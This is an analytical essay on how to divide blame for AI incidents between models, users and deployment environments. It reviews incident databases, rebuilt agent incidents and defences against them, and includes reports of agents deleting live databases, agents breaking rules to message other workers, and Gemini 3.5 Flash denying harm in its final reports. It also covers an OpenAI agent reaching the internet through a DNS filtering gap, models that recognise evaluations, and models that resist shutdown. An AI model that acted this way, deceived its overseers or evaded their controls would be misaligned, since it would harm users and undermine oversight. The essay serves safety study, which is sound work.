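In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure, so it counts among their 196 model or technical failures. But they consider the model's error ordinary and think the incident was serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded.

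Suppose ten schools use this detector and each gets one such false alarm. At nine of them, a staff member looks at the picture and cancels the alarm. The tenth has no staff check, and armed police arrive. Only the tenth becomes an incident, and the coder records one model failure. But the model failed at all ten schools, and the tenth differs only in lacking the check.

The same rule can also understate the model's share. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to create nude images of their classmates. The incident's code is "malicious use", which leaves out the fact that the app would undress anyone in a photograph. The user usually acts last with an image generator, while the model usually acts last with an AI agent. With driver-assistance systems, control can change just before a crash. Hoffmann cites an NHTSA investigation that found many crashes in which the system had handed control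 back less than a second before impact, so a coder who asked who was in control at the end would blame the driver.

Coders can avoid this problem by recording every contributing factor, as Treat and colleagues did for crashes in Indiana. Hoffmann's method also allows this. Li and colleagues had a label for failures with both kinds of cause but used it for only 2% of records. That seems low, given that the model and its surroundings both contributed to the incidents at Replit, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The figure may be low because people writing bug reports stop looking for causes once they find one thing to fix.

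### What the records leave out

Press coverage favours sudden and shocking events, so Hoffmann expects integration harm to be underrepresented. Jiao and colleagues make a similar point about children who slowly become dependent on a chatbot, because there may be no single day when something reportable happens. Companies' own filings add little to this coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues found that they included fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

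Even a well-covered incident may lack the evidence needed to assign a cause. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that outsiders rarely learn how a system was configured, and that logs may be inadequate, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. Without the prompts, someone classifying the incident cannot tell whether the model ignored an instruction or the user never gave it. Paeth and colleagues think that some of these gaps would remain even with mandatory reporting, and that it may be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI. They recommend methods that make the uncertainty explicit, such as labelling each cause as "known" or "potential".

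A single entry can also represent many harms. For example, one entry in the AI Incident Database covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

None of these collections counts the times people used an AI system and nothing went wrong. Suppose one model runs in two products, with 50 incidents in the first and five in the second. If people used each product a million times, something about the first product or its users makes incidents ten times as likely. If they used the first product ten million times and the second product one million times, the rates are identical. Road safety researchers can divide deaths by miles driven, but the public has no comparable figures for most AI products.

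### What would a complete record need?

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more detailed collection of incidents involving AI agents and similar systems in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Its 487 records include fields such as the trigger, the system's autonomy and any safeguards. The AI agent itself acted in 380 of the incidents. The AI was a target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and someone only prompted a response from it in two.

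The 380 records are 78% of the total, but the model didn't necessarily cause 78% of the harm, because only 184 of the 487 records involve any actual harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second could see those labels while reviewing them, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The study's researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

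The registry is still a useful test of how much of a matrix public evidence can fill. With the technical and organisational columns merged, the matrix for AI incidents has nine cells. Each cell below lists what a record would need, followed by what the registry contains.

| Phase | Model | User and others affected | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Exact version, relevant training and known bad habits. Registry: vendor and type of AI | Full instructions, and what the user knew of the risks. Registry: what triggered the event | Permissions, scaffold, and who approved them. Registry: tool access unknown in all 487 records |
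| Event | Every output and action, in order. Registry: whether the AI agent acted, and how independently | Whether anyone could have stepped in. Registry: whether actions needed approval | Which safeguards existed and whether they worked. Registry: outcome missing in 390 records |
| Post-event | What the model reported, and any repairs it tried. Registry: no dedicated field described | Who suffered, and how much. Registry: whether harm occurred; financial losses poorly covered | Backups, recovery time and later changes. Registry: a field for repairs; reversibility poorly covered |

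The registry is strongest on the middle cell of the model column and weakest on the environment. Kumar and colleagues rightly code a missing safeguard outcome as unknown, since a safeguard may have existed even if the source doesn't mention it. They also point out that people seldom report safeguards that worked.

These gaps can bias any estimate of the model's share. A news report may describe an AI agent deleting a database but omit that the agent's account had far more authority than the task required. Someone classifying the incident from that report will blame the agent. The deployer could fill this gap by listing the account's permissions at the time, which is much easier than explaining why the model deleted the database.

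## What do experiments show when the model, the user or the surroundings change?

Researchers who work from incident records have to guess whether a harm would have happened without its supposed cause. In an experiment, they can remove the cause and run the same model again. Three recent sets of experiments do something similar. One changes the system around the model, one changes the person who receives its advice, and one changes the facts of the situation.

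### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

For their ROGUE-AI project, Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of incidents in which an AI agent did harm through a tool, and checked each against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of the reports. Two conflicted with their sources altogether, including a story about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

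In 199 of the incidents, an agent's own choice led to the harm and researchers could test it without training a new model. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of these as 108 replications, each an offline copy of the situation with invented data. All but two have at least one control. The main kind is a matched control, which is the same replication without the hazard named in the report as the cause. AI agents built the replications, a model from another company reviewed each one, and ordinary code checked whether files, money or data were missing. The researchers did not trust the agents' own accounts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did leave out or deny the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

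They define the effect of a hazard as

effect = *P*(harm with the hazard) − *P*(harm without the hazard)

where each *P* is the probability that a session ends in harm. The second term is there because an agent might do the same damage without the hazard, and that damage shouldn't count as the hazard's effect.

In the Replit rebuild, an agent working under a code freeze receives a complaint that a search feature is broken. The project's tests wipe and recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair destroys 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Current models destroyed the records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions, an estimated effect of about 0.5.

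That figure is an average over several models. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 60 further sessions with the shared database, so the estimated effect for that model is zero. The shared database made the deletion possible, but some models stopped before causing it.

Five recent models were tested on the whole set, usually with three sessions per condition. They did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The table gives the rates for sessions with the hazard. Some replications appear in more than one row.

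| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 19% | 18% | 25% | 33% | 31% |
| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 20% | 24% | 29% | 31% |
| Untrusted instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page | 43 | 0% | 7% | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| Malicious or altered tools | 13 | 62% | 49% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
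| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 32% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Disregard of a user's explicit rule | 8 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 23% |

The researchers put a known hazard in every session, so these rates of 18% to 33% don't estimate how often an AI agent would do harm on an ordinary job. The comparison with the controls is more useful because it shows that the hazards in these rebuilds lead current models into harm, and that the same jobs cause almost no harm without them.

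Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 replications, including later attempts. In the main runs, the five models did harm in 57 replications. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in another 23, and 16 more reproduced it after the researchers revised them, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. The other 12 never reproduced it, mostly because the original reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

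The researchers also rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents with impossible tasks began to use a message board. They gave 70 agents separate machines and withheld a necessary key from half of them. When a line in a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When that line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. In a larger run, 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. That run also included an extra sentence about scoring, so it shows that the rule wasn't enough, but not how much it helped. The rebuild did not reproduce the attack, which relied on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test cannot copy.

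### Mostly accidents

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real-world harm. Only ten involved an attacker, and only two were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In the other 62, the agent was usually doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary danger. For example, one user had told an email assistant to recommend messages for deletion but not to delete any itself. When the conversation history grew too long, the assistant condensed it, dropped that rule in the process, and went on to erase over 200 messages.

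Another 89 incidents in the catalogue are attacks that researchers carried out on real products to expose a weakness, and 76 of those are prompt injections. Someone who judged the risks from these demonstrations would prepare mainly for attackers, but the reported harm gives more reason to worry about agents working on the wrong database or with too much authority.

Like the other public collections, the catalogue has gaps. It may miss successful data thefts because victims may never discover them, whereas a deleted database is hard to miss. Attackers may also become more active as agents handle more money. Still, defences that look for malicious instructions could not have stopped most of the 62 accidents, because those accidents involved no such instructions.

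### Does the model explain only 2%?

Wang and colleagues also found that differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. Root causes are groups of replications, so the 18% may overlap with the 75%.

The replications account for a large share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) because their harm rates were far apart. All five models did harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. The models' overall averages were fairly close, so differences between models account for a small share.

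Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and task, which is a fair description of these five models in these 108 situations. But a model that always noticed the hazard and stopped would have prevented nearly all of the harm, so the result doesn't mean that the models contributed only 2% of it or that better models could prevent only 2%.

The share of variance attributed to models or environments depends on which ones the researchers included. Suppose that model P does harm in 10% of sessions in an easy environment and 50% in a hard one, while a similar model, Q, does harm in 14% and 54%. The averages for the two environments are 12% and 52%, each 20 points from the overall mean of 32%, which gives a variance of 20² = 400. The averages for the two models are 30% and 34%, each two points from the mean, which gives a variance of 2² = 4.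 The models therefore account for 4/404, or about 1%, of the total variance.

Now replace Q with an older model, R, which does harm in 50% and 90% of sessions.

| What the researchers test | Harm rates | Variance between environments | Variance between models | Models' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q in an easy and a hard environment | P: 10%, 50%; Q: 14%, 54% | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| P and R in the same two environments | P: 10%, 50%; R: 50%, 90% | 400 | 400 | 50% |
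| P and R in two similar environments | P: 10%, 14%; R: 50%, 54% | 4 | 400 | 99% |

Model P is equally dangerous in the easy environment every time, but the models' share ranges from 1% to 99%. The biologist Richard Lewontin made the same objection to arguments about how much of a human trait comes from genes. As *Diversity and its causes* recounts, he wrote that such a division depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled".

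The five models in ROGUE-AI all belonged to a recent generation, so they were more like P and Q than P and R. Adding older or weaker models to the main comparison would almost certainly have raised the models' share. In 23 replications, only such models reproduced the original failure. One of these replications copies an incident in which an agent sent $441,000 in cryptocurrency after getting the unit wrong. GPT-5.6-luna never repeated that mistake in 60 further sessions, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did.

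A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did somewhat better than the five earlier ones. On 63 of the replications, it did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the others. The margin of error on the 12% runs from 9% to 18%, so it may not be better than the best of them. It also avoided harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had repeated the harm. But Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies for 30 other replications, so the comparison leaves out many of the cases most likely to trigger the filter.

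Averages over all hazards also hide differences on particular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 28% of them. That difference matters a lot to a company whose agent reads email from strangers. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker, so its resistance to untrusted instructions did not make it careful in general.

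The model's share differs considerably in other studies. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed how well coding agents solve programming tasks, a measure of ability, not harm. The model accounted for 53% of the variance across 166 runs on one leaderboard, but 81% in the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. The 81% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 54% to 93%.

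*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond their authorised task, for example by copying passwords into a file. In 10,000 runs with harmless requests, the choice of coding agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenHands, explained 56% of the variation between pairings of software and model. The choice of model explained 21%, and particular combinations of the two explained the other 23%. However, the test adapted to each pairing and concentrated on situations that had already caused trouble, so the pairings did not all face the same mix of situations.

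An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows how fragile such rankings are. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the software around it. OpenHands was the safest software in that study, with rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, but in *SNARE* a pairing that used OpenHands had the highest rate of all, 57.2%. Both studies suggest that the software matters a great deal, but a deployer could not safely choose a product from either one alone.

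### Warnings, approvals and other defences

To find out why agents did harm, Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model had repeated most often and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the models did harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

| Change | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
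| A note that states both | 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note told the agent that the tests would drop the production database. The neutral note was the same length, so the improvement came from the content of the warning, not the interruption. The agents seem to have needed someone to connect a fact with its consequences. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions the researchers examined, an agent had already read something that revealed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting.

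Somebody has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it. A deployer who knows that the tests wipe a live database could give the tests another database instead of writing a warning. Warnings are more useful where software can generate them for a whole class of actions, for example by listing everything a command is about to delete.

Some models also ignored warnings. In 208 harmful sessions, the researchers went back to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, with small changes to what it had read. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed the harm, usually because the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the hazard and went ahead in 22 of its 49 sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49, compared with 0 of 34, 3 of 42 and 2 of 34 for the other three models. Better information would prevent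 less of the harm from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which would need different training or a barrier outside the model.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences based on the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The totals below combine the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) |
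| Checks on tools, such as narrower credentials and spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Approval of actions by a simulated user | 0 of 135 |
| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 |

The replications differed from one defence to another, so these rates are not a strict ranking. The researchers then designed attacks to get past the defences. With these attacks, the harm rate rose to 28% against the checks on tools but only to 5% against data tracking. The researchers did not test user approval in this way.

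The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It approved only what the task required, whereas Grigorev agreed to `terraform destroy`. The perfect score shows what careful approval could achieve, but busy people will probably do worse.

Requiring approval can also leave work unfinished. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) when it needed approval, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. It may have stopped to wait for approval. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with approval than without it, though again the tasks weren't the same.

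### How far can a rebuild be trusted?

Rebuilding an incident can show that a hazard can cause a certain harm, but not that it did so in the original incident. Incident reports rarely name the exact model, the system prompt or the earlier conversation, so Wang and colleagues filled the gaps with neutral assumptions. A second AI system rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and for five of them the two versions had different outcomes on whether the incident repeated. Seven of the replications that produced harm lacked a control that differed only in the hazard.

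Most sessions used a simple scaffold written by the researchers, which may be more or less safe than a commercial product. They also ran ten replications of destructive actions in Codex and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions, always in the same replication. In that one, the agent copies files that are only empty placeholders for documents stored online, then deletes the originals. The models did about as much harm in the researchers' scaffold. That is reassuring for these ten replications, but it is little evidence about browsers, payments or email.

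### The same answer for a different person

ROGUE-AI barely varies the user, but *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) kept the model's answer the same and changed who would receive it. The researchers wrote general questions about health and money based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have debt, a chronic illness and little social contact.

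Another AI model then judged how safe each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, first without knowing who had asked and then with a client's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, and between 5 and 6 for clients with low vulnerability. Because the answers were identical, the answering model's behaviour can't explain the difference.

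People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so a second experiment included one, three or five facts about the client in the question, which gave the models a chance to adapt. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but were still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the client. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would mention. The two lists were nearly the same, which suggests that users already have a good idea of what matters.

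Nobody in this study followed the advice, so the study measures predicted risk, not harm. The researchers also didn't check the AI judge's scores against those of human experts. The judge may give advice a lower score just because the user's profile mentions debts and illnesses, even if the advice is fine. But it gave financial advice a higher score for people with low vulnerability, so adding a profile didn't always lower the score.

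*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a later study, found a similar pattern in real conversations. It scored ChatGPT's health advice to users in four countries, with and without information about their health from earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk once the judge knew the user's history. Only 6% to 10% of those first rated high-risk became low-risk.

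The experiments show that one safety score for an answer can be about right for an average user and badly wrong for the people most likely to get hurt. This is not evidence that vulnerable users cause their own harm, because a chatbot could ask about a person's medicines before it gives advice, and a deployer could require it to.

### When the safe action becomes harmful

Circumstances can also change while the model and the user stay the same. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models on 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety test, then repeated each one with an added fact that made the original safe choice harmful. Leaving an unfamiliar process running on a file server may be sensible if it looks like a scheduled backup, but if the process turns out to be encrypting the company's files, somebody should stop it at once.

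They measured how often a model that had chosen the safe action at first kept choosing it after the change:

brittleness = number of times the model kept the old choice / number of times it had chosen correctly at first

Average brittleness was 32.4% on the safety dilemmas and 15.1% on two sets of ordinary common-sense questions changed in similar ways. All 12 models were more brittle on the safety dilemmas. In dilemmas about scarce resources, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the change, but brittleness afterwards varied widely by model, from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who saw only the scores from before the change would have thought these models about equally safe.

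Lack of understanding explains only some of the failures. Choi and Kwon asked three models what the old choice would now lead to, and the models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of the 320 cases where they had stuck with that choice. They may not have worked out the consequence when choosing. This fits ROGUE-AI's finding that agents did better when a warning spelled out the consequence.

Brittleness also varied with the wording of the prompt. For seven of the models, it averaged 25.0% in the standard test and 19.9% when the prompt included an instruction to work out the best option again. When the prompt described the new fact as unverified, the average rose to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Sticking to a cautious choice is often reasonable if someone might be lying about an emergency, so some of the measured brittleness may be justified suspicion. The test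 also forces a choice from a fixed list, while a real agent could check whether the new fact is true.

Choi and Kwon then wrote 24 scenarios to test the filters that deployers put between a model and its tools. Three filters that received only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because "wait for review" looks harmless on its own. A filter that also received the current state of the system caught all 24 and allowed all the correct actions. This is a best case, because the researchers gave the filter the fact that made each action harmful. But it shows that an otherwise accurate filter can fail because it lacks information.

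### Fitting the experiments together

The experiments measure different things, so their percentages can't be combined. Each one holds some factors constant while changing another.

| Study | What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | The hazard in the agent's surroundings | The model and the task | Harm falls from between 18% and 33% to at most 1% |
| *Safe for Whom?*, first experiment | The person who receives the answer | The answer | Safety score falls from 5 to 3 for highly vulnerable people |
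| Context-flip test | One fact about the situation | The model and the available actions | Models keep a choice that has become harmful 32% of the time |

In all three experiments, the same model can be safe or unsafe depending on something outside it. Models also respond differently to the same change, which researchers call an interaction. When an interaction is strong, no fixed share of the harm belongs to the model, because the effect of changing the model depends on the user and the surroundings.

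A scaffold can raise one model's safety score and lower another's, and an average across models can hide this difference almost completely. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models through four safety tests, both directly and inside three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. Yet on a test of sycophancy, one scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, an average improvement of one point. Part of the change came from the scaffold often removing the multiple-choice options before passing the questions on. A deployer would still need to test the model inside the scaffold it plans to use, because neither the model's own score nor the scaffold's average effect would have predicted the result.

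## When is the model the right place to act?

When Wang and colleagues removed the hazard from an AI agent's surroundings, nearly all of the harm disappeared. But they knew what the hazard was, because they were rebuilding incidents that had already happened. Grigorev did not know that AWS would delete his backups along with the database, so he could not have removed that hazard in advance. A model that checks what it is about to delete gives some protection even when nobody has noticed the danger.

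### One fix for every deployment

A developer that improves a model improves every product built on it, while a safeguard in the deployment system works only where somebody installs it. Suppose retraining a model would prevent 70% of a certain harm. A safeguard would prevent 95% where installed, but only 60% of deployers would install it. Across all deployments, the safeguard would prevent 57% of the harm (0.6 × 0.95), so retraining would do more good. A deployer willing to install the safeguard should still prefer it, because that deployer would get the full 95% reduction. Doing both would leave about 13% of the harm across all deployments (0.30 × 0.43), provided the two measures fail independently.

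Independence is hard to achieve when both measures rely on the same model. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that institutions usually pass an important decision through several people, who can catch each other's mistakes. A model merges much of that judgment into one network, and every copy shares its flaws. A company that asks a second copy of a model to check the first may therefore get the same mistake twice, a problem reliability engineers call common-mode failure. This matters for OpenAI, which expects in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that AI models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models.

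Singhal also objects that AI companies' safety frameworks put the model "on trial" for choices that people made. People wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its principles and set the thresholds for testing it. Singhal borrows a comparison from the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a speed bump continues an engineer's work after the engineer has left. Training also preserves people's choices, though sometimes with results that none of them expected. This is a good reason not to hold the model solely responsible for its failures, but it doesn't justify leaving the model alone, because developers can change it by changing the data or the ranking guidelines.

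System-safety writers can reply that the developer's training, testing and release process is part of the system. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

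The fault was in the model, but finding it required a test, and managers had to act on the result. In 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Both models had a bad disposition, so the difference in outcome came largely from the organisation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments at other developers, including conditions for halting development and set times for evaluating a model during training and before and after deployment.

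OpenAI also set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Singhal argues that passing such a test shows only that a model stayed within limits its developer chose, not that society would accept the remaining risk. That criticism applies equally to a developer's rules for permissions and monitoring.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. Hugging Face used such a model, GLM-5.2, when the filters on commercial models blocked its investigation. These models may have no deployer to write a system prompt, watch for misuse or limit the tools. A criminal who runs one can leave out all of these safeguards, so the only protection left is whatever the developer built into the model.

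That protection is easy to damage, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because the user then has to supply the missing knowledge. The developer also cannot update copies already downloaded, so it can no longer fix every deployment at once.

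The developer can best prevent harm before it publishes a model's weights, when it can still decide not to. After that, other people have to act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. A hosting company could monitor a downloadable model much as a developer monitors its own, though an attacker with enough hardware would not need a host. Possible victims can also strengthen their defences, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing these duties, but the division makes sense because no single party controls everywhere such a model runs.

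### Models that look for gaps

Unlike a car hitting a guard rail, an AI agent can search for weak points in the barrier. OpenAI's agents did this before they broke into Hugging Face. Two months later, on 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and reached a public chatbot.

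OpenAI's safety argument for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Both assumptions concerned the surrounding system, and the first was false. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

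A simple formula shows how the model and the barrier combine:

expected escapes = *N* × *a* × *b*

Here *N* is the number of runs, *a* is the share of runs in which the model tries to escape, and *b* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With a million runs, and with *a* and *b* both at one in a thousand, we should expect one escape. If a more capable model's attempts succeed ten times as often, the expected number rises to ten, unless its developer makes attempts ten times rarer or strengthens the barrier.

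*a* and *b* play the same role in the formula, but they behave differently over time. As models improve, *b* can rise even if the barrier stays the same, and engineers can estimate it only for the kinds of attack they have thought of. A model that seldom tries to escape is safer even if the barrier has an undiscovered gap. This is a strong argument for better training, and there is no counterargument to it from road safety.

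But *a* is hard to measure too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so a model that makes few attempts during testing might behave well only in tests. Behaviour also depends on context, and a model that never tries to escape during ordinary coding may still try when someone gives it an impossible task.

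OpenAI has responded by working on both factors. In August 2026 it described three safeguards: alignment training to make harmful actions less likely, monitoring to detect them, and security measures to limit what a model can access. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By then it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

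In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for frontier models in research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives some of the details. OpenAI now trains these models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, but unlike the automatic stop, this depends on someone deciding to use it.

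Developers disagree about how far they can rely on such barriers. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent behaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were describing models that outsiders could not examine.

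### Harm without a second chance

Road safety researchers could test a barrier by counting deaths before and after it went up, because thousands of people died on similar roads. If an AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, nobody could run that comparison, and in the worst cases there might be no one left to carry out the measures in the post-event row.

A long period without a disaster is also less reassuring than it seems. If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is

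(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 30 quiet years, we could rule out only a risk greater than about 10% a year, with the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk greater than one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 quiet years, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

Rescue measures lose much of their value when a harm is irreversible, which is a reason to focus on prevention, the first row of the matrix. That row has four columns, and prevention can happen in any of them. For example, a laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous virus for an unknown customer prevents the disaster, whatever the model wrote. People who worry about catastrophes often conclude that the model itself must be safe from the start, but irreversibility doesn't make the model column more important than the others.

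Other industries have ways to deal with accidents that are too rare to count. One is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI writes that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities can bring behaviour that nobody expected. The escape of 20 September illustrates the difficulty. The assumption about internet access was false, although having stated it made it clear why the run had to stop.

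Kroll and colleagues reject the search for catastrophic risk "from AI" as such, especially from hypothetical future inventions. They think people who pursue it treat AI as an alien technology for which society must reinvent safety. In their view, this community has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and overlooks how risk arises when the parts of a real system interact.

Bengio and colleagues explain why many researchers worry about the model itself. A capable system can usually achieve more of whatever goal it has if it stays in operation and acquires more resources, so it may seek both even though nobody intended it to. Training on human writing may also teach a model to imitate human drives, and rewarding it for answers that people like may teach it to influence them. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown, and they expect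 the danger to grow with capability. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

The objection that the risks are hypothetical is less convincing after the events of 2026. Kroll and colleagues also stress that people knew about the hazards before disasters like the *Challenger* explosion and failed to act, which counts against waiting for proof. Their complaint about misplaced attention is stronger, because in both of OpenAI's escapes a persistent model encountered a flaw in the network around it, and someone who studied only the model would have missed that flaw.

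### Guarantees about a model

Developers who want to act on the model need a way to show that it is safe. Google DeepMind tried to do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a model with aims its developers did not intend would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm in secret. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have enough of these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause such harm.

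Six outside reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they ask whether the "AI model" in the argument is only the trained network or also includes its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind had not specified which it meant. Its argument covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Search and Android. The same network has far more opportunity to do damage in the second case.

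The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Privileged access and weak checks were enough to cause both failures, without either company hiding anything.

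These were accidents, and Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so these cases don't disprove DeepMind's argument about secretive models. But they suggest that a badly intentioned model with the same access might need only one harmful change that looked routine. The reviewers add that "mundane unreliability" could also cause severe harm, which an argument about secret aims would not cover.

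Proof that a model lacks an ability also goes out of date. Developers want models to understand their own circumstances better, which makes them more useful, so each new version weakens the argument that the model lacks the ability. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to make a real decision or written it as research. They also praise the safety case's clarity, which made it possible to find these gaps.

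Even a rating of a model's abilities can depend on its surroundings. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A laboratory that gives such a model tools during development is already deploying it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the rating requires safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release the model.

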